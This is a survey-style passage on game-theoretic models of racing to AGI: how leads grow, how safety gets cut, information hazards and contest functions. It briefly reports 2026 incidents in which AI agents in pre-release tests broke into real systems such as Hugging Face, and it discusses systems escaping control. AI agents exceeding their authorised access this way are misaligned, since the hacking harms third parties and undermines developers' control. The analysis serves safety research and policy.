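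The lead grows without limit if λ_x is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion. It also grows without limit when both gaps would close on their own, provided that the product of the widening forces, βρ, is greater than the product of the closing forces, λ_x·λ_z. Sytsma calls this second case a development flywheel. In one of his examples, λ_x and λ_z are −0.2 and β and ρ are 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and λ_x·λ_z is only 0.04. In another, where progress stalls, βρ is 0.005 and λ_x·λ_z is 0.0625, so the lead fades.

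Scarce hardware limits how far the leader can spread its AI, but it can also hold back the follower. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, which allows more use, more learning and still higher income. Sytsma calls any regime in which a lead reinforces itself this way a decisive economic advantage.

Nobody knows these rates for AGI, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with the unknown values drawn at random from wide ranges. The 4,000 runs each covered 20 years and were split evenly between fast and slow investment and between head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The two blocs converged in 21 percent of runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. In the other 28 percent, the blocs were diverging, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

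A longer head start barely changed how often the blocs converged, but it made hundredfold gaps more likely. With fast investment, their share rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one.

These percentages reflect the ranges Sytsma chose more than they reflect the likely future. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive, and a positive value makes the lead grow in this model. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Nearly four in five runs with a positive value reached that gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI will speed up its own improvement and whether the follower can share in the speed-up. The top of the λ_x range comes from a rough calculation in which only the leader has automated AI research.

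Sytsma says clearly that the simulation is not a forecast. It assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour, that the rates stay constant, and that neither trade nor alliances help the follower. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead could settle at a large but finite size. The model also leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so it describes the spread only for a race that ends safely.

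Sytsma also tested measures that the follower takes against the leader once the leader is five times richer. The strongest package slows the leader's research and hardware growth. Among runs that had been heading for a hundredfold gap, it prevented that gap in 93 percent of those with a negative λ_x but only 12 percent of those with a positive λ_x. Acting earlier generally worked better.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, draw a different lesson from the fear of a lasting lead. They argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race that endangers the United States. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it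 down. The strategy is modelled on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

In the RAND game, this strategy raises B, the payoff of coming second. If the United States could raise its own B from 60 to 80 in the example above, its gain from accelerating alone would fall from 8 to 4, and at c = 5 it would no longer want to accelerate alone. Its rival's incentives might change too, since military superiority is worth less against a country that can withstand it. Unlike a moratorium, the strategy can begin without the rival's consent. Given Sytsma's results, resilience might not be enough if λ_x were positive, because the leader's advantage would keep growing.

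### How far behind the followers are

The lags researchers can measure so far are short. Many of them are between closed models, which users can reach only through their developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a public closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, which is Chinese, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American one. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

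Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. In *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, it reported a lag of around three months in October 2025, and one of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

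The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public tests may therefore make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

Trailing models also earn money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two open Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken the American lab Anthropic to more than 65 billion dollars in annualised revenue. If cheap models stay good enough, they would raise L and lower V by forcing the leaders to cut their prices. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper,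 open alternative.

This evidence fits a small spread in today's market for AI models and counts against a strongly self-reinforcing lead so far. At the top of Sytsma's range, the technology gap would double about every 17 months, but the measured lags since 2024 show no such steady growth. However, time is an imperfect measure of the gap, because a follower that stays three months behind falls further behind in capability if progress speeds up.

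The measurements also cover only models the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A lab that kept its best system for its own research could have a longer lead than any of these figures show, and such research is how λ_x could turn positive.

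## When winning can destroy everyone, including the winner

A long lead is worth having only if the winner's own system doesn't destroy the prize. In the simplest case, nothing the rivals do changes that risk. Suppose the prize survives with probability q. In Tullock's contest between two rivals at r = 1, a rival's expected payoff is

q · p_i · V − x_i

This is an ordinary contest for a prize of qV, so each rival spends qV/4. If V is 100 and q, the prize's chance of surviving, is 80 percent, each spends 20 instead of 25, and the rest of the theory still applies.

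A catastrophe could also cost each rival far more than the lost prize. If D is that extra harm, the payoff becomes

q · p_i · V − (1 − q) · D − x_i

The new term doesn't depend on how much a rival spends, so each rival spends 20 whether D is zero or a million. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) makes a similar argument about the race for AGI, that because a catastrophe would harm every rival equally, its size doesn't affect the decision to deploy, and even an enormous one deters nobody.

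However, shared harm cancels only if it is also equally likely whatever the rival does. That is roughly the position of the rivals Tan describes, who expect the other side to deploy anyway and so gain no protection by waiting.

The cancellation fails once a rival's own choice changes the risk. Suppose a shortcut would raise a lab's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent and lower the prize's chance of survival from 90 to 80 percent. If D is 0, the lab's expected payoff rises from 45 to 48, so it takes the shortcut. If D is 100, its payoff falls from 35 to 28, so it doesn't. The lab is indifferent when D is 30. If the shortcut left the chance of survival at 90 percent, it would raise the lab's expected payoff by 9 at any value of D.

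### Cutting corners to get ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team chooses how careful to be, but not how much to spend. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

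A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Here V is 1 and L is 1 − e, so e is the prize spread as a share of V.

The other important number is μ. At μ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest. At μ = 10, it gains only a tenth as much, so it has less reason to drop them.

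Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are all in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium in which they choose the same safety level s. We then let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε.

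The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With two teams, for example, the cut changes the result only if the rival was ahead by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is es · ε/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Its AI is then less likely to succeed by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The two balance when

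es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero. Even when μ is lower, competition need not drive safety to zero, because the gain from cutting corners shrinks as s falls and winning with an AI that will probably fail is worth little.

For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5 and the risk is 50 percent. At e = 0.5, the risk is zero.

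### Teams that know where they stand

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A weak team has little to lose by being careless, since its carelessness matters only if it wins. In equilibrium, each team chooses

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The stronger team still wins, but its lead in score is only 0.3, compared with 0.6 in capability. With scores so close together, a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins, and this pushes strong teams to be less careful too. At μ = 1, the better of two random capabilities averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the risk is 67 percent.

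Finally, suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the strongest team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking therefore gets the second team less than s − Δ, while staying behind gets it (1 − e)s, so it stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, and wins.

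With two teams and μ = 1, the lead averages one third, so at e = 1 the risk is again 67 percent. At e = 0.5 the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead, and completely safe with any lead above 0.5, so the average risk falls to 42 percent.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
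| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In all three rows, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on e and μ. When capability matters a lot, as in the last row, private knowledge is dangerous only if every team is weak, which is rare, whereas public knowledge is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close in capability, which is more common.

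This result is a reason to be uneasy about publishing detailed comparisons of AI labs, but it depends on the details of the model. Armstrong and colleagues, writing in *AI & Society* in 2016, offer it as a guide only if it holds in more realistic models. In a later model, from *Information Hazards in AI Races*, learning rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk. One way it can lower the risk is that a team may find it is far behind and give up the prize.

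Armstrong and colleagues draw two other lessons that don't depend on secrecy. One is to raise μ by steering research towards approaches where taking risks gives little advantage. The other is to lower e by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies another way to lower e, in which firms promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose two teams at e = 1 each pledge half the prize to causes that both value half as much as keeping the money. A successful AI is then worth 0.75 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser. The gap is two thirds of the winner's payoff, so the teams behave as if e were two thirds. If neither team knows either team's capability and μ is 1, the risk of catastrophe drops from 50 to 25 percent.

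Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.375, so both gain by promising to give money away. In Bova and colleagues' design, the promise takes effect only when every competitor has signed. They also mention that the winner may become powerful enough to break its promise, which is harder to fix.

### The most reckless rival

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. The danger was either real or not, and they had to decide without being sure which.

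In Polborn's model, each rival chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, from x = 0 to a maximum of x̄. If any rival reaches a critical level, which is unknown and the same for everyone, all of them suffer a catastrophe. F(x) is the probability that a rival at level x has reached it, so the probability of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level that any rival chooses. If there is no catastrophe, the rivals' chances of winning the prize follow Tullock's formula, with x as the effort and α as the decisiveness, so looser restraints make a rival more likely to win.

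Winning is worth π_i to rival i, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1, so its expected payoff is

(1 − F(x_max)) · p_i · π_i − F(x_max)

Loosening restraints has no downside except the added risk. A rival with a small π fears a catastrophe much more than it wants to win. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, wrote in his memoir that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. Polborn reads this as a π of 0, though Compton was later willing to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million.

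Suppose one rival is more cautious than another. It could raise its chance of winning by loosening its restraints to match the other, and this would add no risk of catastrophe because the less cautious rival already determines that risk. So in any equilibrium in which rivals don't choose at random, all of them are equally cautious, even those that want the prize only slightly.

Suppose all the rivals are at the same level. None of them gains by tightening its restraints alone, because that would worsen its odds and leave the risk unchanged. The equilibrium can therefore fail only if one of them wants to loosen further. Loosening adds the same risk whoever does it, but the rival with the highest π has the most to gain. If that rival does not want to loosen, neither do the others, so its preferences alone decide which levels can last. A rival with a π of 0.01 racing against one with a π of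 0.1 ends up as reckless as if its own π were 0.1.

Complete recklessness, with both rivals at x̄, is always an equilibrium because neither can loosen any further. As in Tan's cancellation, if one rival is at x̄, the risk is F(x̄) whatever the other does, so the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the other's choice. Hirshleifer argued that rivals in games like this naturally settle on the safest equilibrium. That seems optimistic for rivals who distrust each other, so the risks calculated below are best read as lower limits.

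To find the safest equilibrium, take two rivals with the same π, and let the risk rise in proportion to x, so that F(x) = γx. Suppose both are at the same level and one loosens its restraints by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by about α/4 percentage points. The risk also rises by 1 percent of its current value. A catastrophe would cost the rival 1, plus the π/2 it could otherwise expect from the contest. The gain and the loss balance when

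(1 − F) · π · α/4 = F · (1 + π/2)

Rearranged, this is

F / (1 − F) = απ / (4 + 2π)

Let π = 0.1, so both rivals fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win. At α = 3 the right-hand side is 0.071, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6.7 percent. At α = 30 it is 0.71, and the risk is about 42 percent. The contest is also more decisive at α = 30, where a rival whose x is 5 percent higher than the other's wins about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent at α = 3.

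At α = 30, each rival's expected payoff is about −0.39, compared with 0.05 if both had kept x close to zero. If complete recklessness carried only a 30 percent risk, it would be the only equilibrium for any α above 18.

Surprisingly, γ has dropped out of the formula. If safety research made the technology half as dangerous at every level, the rivals would loosen their restraints twice as far and face the same risk as before. The research would help only if it brought the risk of complete recklessness, γx̄, below the level the rivals would otherwise choose. The exact offset depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to x, but labs in Gan's model also offset part of a safety gain by racing faster.

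Polborn also considers what would change if x were a costly investment, as it partly is for a lab that buys computing power to get ahead. Rivals that value winning much less than the most eager one could then choose a lower x. A very decisive contest might not lead to complete recklessness if raising x further cost enough. Otherwise, Polborn expects the main results to hold.

### Whose mistake ends the race

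The models differ in whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, it is the winner's. In Polborn's model, it is that of the least restrained rival, whoever wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model close to Polborn's, since the danger depends on the more advanced of two firms. In Gan's model, every lab adds a risk of its own.

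Suppose lab A's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and lab B's has a 40 percent chance, and the two labs are equally likely to win whatever they do about safety. The table shows the total risk under each rule and how it changes if either lab becomes safer.

| Whose system can cause the catastrophe | A at 5%, B at 40% | A improves to 0% | B improves to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's | 22.5% | 20% | 5% |
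| The least safe lab's | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Any lab's, independently | 43% | 40% | 10% |

Under all three rules, most of the possible gain comes from making lab B safer. Extra care by lab A lowers the risk under the first and third rules but has no effect under the second.

Events in 2026 count against the first rule, at least as a complete account. That summer, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran their own code on its production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real-world systems in pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models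 become more capable.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe in the sense used here, but they happened before the companies had released the models involved, let alone won the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's system can cause harm. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, every lab running one would be a source of danger, including those well behind the leader.

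That doesn't settle the choice between the other two rules. Polborn's rule fits a danger that comes from the technology itself, as with the atmosphere, because if one bomb of a given size is safe, so is another. But two AI labs at the same level of restraint may train their systems differently, and one could lose control while the other doesn't, so the risk would be higher than in Polborn's model. If each lab had an independent 6.7 percent chance of failing, the total risk would be about 13 percent. If the labs share methods and blind spots, their failures would tend to coincide, and the total would be closer to 6.7 percent.

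The rules could also apply one after the other. During development, a lab might have to survive its rivals' accidents. If the first superintelligence could then prevent any others, the lab's survival might depend only on the winner's safety.

These assumptions already influence what companies promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, once committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

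This is close to Polborn's rule, under which a lab that holds back alone loses the race and protects nobody. That rule also gives a company the best justification for relaxing its own limits, so a company's belief in it is weak evidence that it is true. If every lab adds its own risk, one careful lab's restraint lowers total risk as long as its rivals don't become more reckless in response. If only the winner's safety matters, restraint can backfire by making a less careful rival more likely to win. In that case, Lab A in the table above could cut its own risk to zero and still raise total risk, if doing so lowered its chance of winning from 50 percent to below about 44 percent.

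Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its rivals and resemble the equilibria of the two models. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader does the same in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information race, where a larger lead lets it take more precautions. If all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match or exceed them, as in Polborn's safest equilibrium. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies, and it doesn't rule out pausing in other circumstances.

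### Does caution slow a lab down?

Both models assume the trade-off between safety and speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team loses a unit of score for each unit of safety, and in Polborn's, tighter restraints always weaken a competitor. Industry practice gives this assumption some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Tan points to safety researchers who resigned from leading labs in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety.

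One objection to both models is that safety work can also make a product better. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, a commenter suggested to Armstrong that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Carelessness can also slow a team down, which neither model allows for. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its work on frontier models and later stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

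Whether the objection changes the results depends on which part of a team's safety also improves its product. Suppose the first m units of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model do, and only safety beyond m lowers the team's score. With two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 and no information, the teams in the original model chose a safety level of 0.5. If m is 0.3, they still choose 0.5, because cutting safety slightly from that level brings a team exactly the same gain and loss as before. The risk falls only if m is above 0.5.

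Reducing the competitive disadvantage of safety has a larger effect. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by half a unit instead of a whole one, the teams choose full safety and the risk drops from 50 percent to zero. In Polborn's model, halving the percentage gain in strength from loosening restraints has the same effect as halving α. At α = 30, this lowers the risk from 42 percent to 26 percent.

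The models' conclusions hold even if every lab needs some safety to have a usable product, because they depend on how much speed a lab gives up for extra safety beyond what it would provide anyway.

OpenAI's changes after the breach are a rare case of a company putting figures on the burden of safety measures. Its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and OpenAI writes that stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the 20 percent figure varies widely between kinds of work. Some of the delay also came from hurriedly adding safeguards that might have taken fewer resources to build from the start. The burden may also differ for OpenAI's rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

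Researchers have also measured this trade-off inside models, calling it the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who further trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The model lost more general ability as it became safer. Other methods leave only a slight loss.

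The size of the tax seems to depend on the method, though. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's training data has only a marginal effect on general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one means less of the other. This evidence is mostly about how a model behaves when people use it, and gives little indication of how much a developer would lose by holding back a powerful system until it can show that the system won't escape.

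Customers may pay for some safety too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so both the provider and the agencies have reasons to invest in safety. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

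Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so the result can't show that there is no trade-off between safety and usefulness. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risk. This matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, companies have less reason to invest against harms that are delayed, hard to trace or borne by other people. An agency whose chatbot misleads a customer may hear about it the same week, but a developer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 6 percent gets no such complaint.

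## When the link between effort and winning is unknown

The risk of catastrophe in Polborn's race depends heavily on α, the decisiveness of the contest, and Polborn had to assume its value. The shape of the contest success function is also an assumption, and a different shape can change both the numbers and the kind of outcome a model predicts.

### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula is a ratio form, in which only the ratio of the rivals' efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a difference form, also called logit or logistic, in which only the gap between efforts matters. With two rivals, the first wins with probability

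p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x_1 − x_2)))

where k measures decisiveness, like r in the ratio form. Roussel and colleagues' formula for two states is of this kind, with 1/σ in place of k.

Suppose one lab spends 2 and the other spends 1. The ratio form with r = 1 gives the higher spender a 67 percent chance of winning, and the difference form with k = 1 gives it 73 percent. Now suppose they spend 101 and 100. The higher spender's chance drops to 50.2 percent in the ratio form but stays at 73 percent in the difference form, because the gap is still one unit. If they spend 20 and 10 instead, the ratio form gives 67 percent again, while the difference form gives more than 99.9 percent.

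If efforts are in billions of dollars, the ratio form implies that a one-billion lead loses almost all its value as budgets grow. The difference form implies that a one-billion lead always gives the same advantage, so a lab that keeps spending twice as much as its rival becomes nearly certain to win as the industry grows. The ratio form seems closer to the truth for money.

Whether the ratio or the difference form fits a race may depend on how the lead is measured. The ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithm of effort, since x^r = e^(r·ln x). If a lab's capability rises by one step each time its compute doubles, the same race has a ratio form in compute and a difference form in capability. A modeller therefore has to choose the form and the measure together.

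Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from axioms, which are general properties that a contest might have. The most important is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two rivals don't depend on what a third one does. Given this property, the formula must be the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of other formulas that satisfy a mixture of these last two properties.

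The shared axiom is doubtful for AI. Suppose three labs each have a one in three chance of winning, and two of them sell almost identical systems. If one of those two drops out, the axiom requires the remaining labs to have equal chances. It seems more likely that the lab with the similar system would pick up most of the customers.

### Peace and surrender

The choice of form also determines whether rivals could hold back without an enforced agreement. In Tullock's contest they can't, because any effort, however small, wins against a rival that makes none. In the difference form, a very small effort barely changes the odds. When neither rival is making any effort, an extra unit raises a rival's chance of winning by k/4, so it is worth kV/4. If that is no more than the unit's cost of 1, neither rival wants to start.

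Hirshleifer's example has V = 100 and k = 0.04, which makes kV/4 exactly 1. Both rivals spend nothing and each expects 50, twice what it would keep in Tullock's contest with r = 1. But this peace depends on a modest prize. With a prize of 200 and the same k, the first unit of effort would be worth 2, twice its cost, so at least one rival would spend.

One rival can also surrender. Hirshleifer keeps k at 0.04 and supposes the prize is worth 400 to one rival and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time. The second spends nothing and still has a 7 percent chance of winning, for an expected gain of 6.7. In Tullock's contest with r = 1 and the same two values, the first spends 64, and the second spends 16 and wins 20 percent of the time.

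Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits battles fought under nearly ideal conditions, with full information and no refuges. He thought the difference form suits conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor tires, so the loser need not lose everything. The difference form might therefore suit a company that could live off older models or other lines of business if it left the race.

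Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* shows that, under the difference form, at most one rival spends anything when luck plays a large or middling part and rivals value the prize differently. But several AI companies are spending enormous sums at once. The difference form could still fit if luck plays a small part, in which case some rivals choose their efforts at random. It could also fit if each unit of effort costs more than the last, which Hirshleifer showed can keep both sides active.

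### Estimating decisiveness from one race

Economists have tried to estimate these formulas for other contests, with limited success. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain that researchers usually can't observe effort, so they substitute something they can count, such as casualties in a civil war or the size of an army. These substitutes are inexact, which makes the estimates inaccurate.

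Results also affect effort. A basketball team that is far ahead, for example, rests its best players. To estimate contest success functions from American professional basketball, Jia discarded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, and every game after 31 March, when some teams had little left to play for.

Even with good data, researchers may be unable to tell which formula fits best. A 1965 comparison found that a close relative of the difference form, in which luck follows the bell curve, fitted three data sets considerably better than the difference form did. A year later, another researcher found that the difference form did better on all six data sets examined. Jia and colleagues conclude that the ratio form, the difference form and the bell-curve version are "practically indistinguishable with data".

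They also say that a good data set should cover contests between two individuals, not teams, who know the prize in advance. It should contain upsets too, because if one group of rivals always beats the rest, the estimate has no finite value. AI competition, by contrast, involves several large organisations and an ill-defined prize, and a race to AGI may be run only once.

A single race can provide little evidence about r. Suppose two labs compete, one spends 10 percent more than the other, and the bigger spender wins. In the ratio form, the chance of this result is 50 percent if r = 0, 52 percent if r = 1 and 87 percent if r = 20. The best fit is an infinite r, which makes the result certain. If the smaller spender had won, the best fit would have been r = 0. Jia and colleagues recommend comparing models by how well each predicted the data. By that test, the first result favours r = 20 over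 r = 0 by only 1.7 to 1, which counts as "very slight evidence" on the scale they reproduce.

Smaller contests, such as successive releases of AI models, would supply more data. But companies speed up or change course according to who is ahead, as the basketball teams do, and they rarely disclose how much compute they used for a particular model. Even a good estimate would show only how companies win customers for a few months, which might have little to do with winning a race to AGI.

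The model can still predict spending when r is unknown, because rivals act on their beliefs about r. Suppose two risk-neutral rivals for a prize of 100 think r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. When their efforts are equal, a one percent rise in effort adds r/4 percentage points to the chance of winning, so only the average value of r matters to their choice. Each spends 25, as if r were known to be 1. If both believe that r is 2, each spends 50, even if luck alone decides the winner. To predict spending, an economist would need to know how much the companies think effort affects the chance of winning, which may be easier to find out than the true effect.

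### Does it help to know how strong a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of that model but replace this rule with the difference form. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the odds between two states depend on the gap in their performance and on decisiveness, m. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

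When neither state knows any capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level still comes from balancing the gain from cutting safety against the harm. Luck reduces the gain but not the harm, so states are more careful in less decisive races. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent when the best performer always wins, 42 percent at m = 10, 31 percent at m = 5 and 12 percent at m = 3. When m is below about 2.4, both states choose full safety and the risk is zero.

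Here too, false beliefs alone can raise the risk. If m is really 2 but both states think it is 10, they run a 42 percent risk for almost no advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous.

Suppose instead that everyone knows both capabilities, and that they are equal. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra point of probability is worth its enmity times s, the safety level both states have chosen. Against this, it loses ε in the half of cases in which it wins anyway. The two balance when

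s = 2 / (m · enmity)

At an enmity of 1, s is 0.4 when m = 5 and 0.2 when m = 10, so the risk is 60 and 80 percent respectively. States that know they are equally capable are therefore much more reckless than states that know nothing about capability. States that know they are far apart can be more careful. At m = 5, if one state's capability is 0.75 higher, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins three times in four, while the weaker state chooses 0.27, which makes the risk 33 percent.

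Publishing capabilities can therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how often states turn out to be close. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, no kind of information made the teams safer than complete ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that states that know only their own strength are never safer than states that know nothing. Their new result concerns making private knowledge public. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. They conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when progress is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

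That conclusion is questionable because the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for private knowledge applies luck to capabilities, while in the model luck acts on performance. Stronger states choose more safety, so the states' performances are closer together than their capabilities, and luck decides more of the races. At m = 5, the formula gives a risk of about 40 percent, just above the 39 percent for public knowledge. If luck acts on performance, the risk under private knowledge is only about 30 percent, so public knowledge is more dangerous even though m is below 6. The calculations for states that know nothing are unaffected, because both states then choose the same safety level.

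Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is hard to measure and look for historical signs of it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project then rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and its leaders went ahead with the first test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere.

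The history fits the model, but it fits other explanations too, since the United States had also entered the war. A country can be sure that a bomb can be built without being sure that the side with a small lead will build it first. AI companies could agree that AGI is two years away and still have no idea which of them will get there first.

Finally, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the case where the loser's carelessness can also cause a catastrophe. If the winner's and the loser's safety levels affect the risk equally, a state's own corner-cutting adds only half as much to the risk it faces when it wins. In the example with no information, μ = 1, an enmity of 1 and m = 5, the safety level falls from 0.69 to 0.34, and the risk rises from 31 to 66 percent. Whose mistakes can cause a catastrophe thus matters about as much as decisiveness does.

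### A race measured in months

In the races above, rivals choose how safe to be. Gan instead fixes each lab's safety research at 5 percent of its compute, and each lab chooses how fast to go by dividing the rest between capability research and serving customers. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

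Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and what they learn makes every later level less dangerous. But it also means spending more months with systems that are already dangerous. Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance that no catastrophe happens is e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12, which is about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

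A lab that arrives after T months has an expected payoff of

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Π·p + B)

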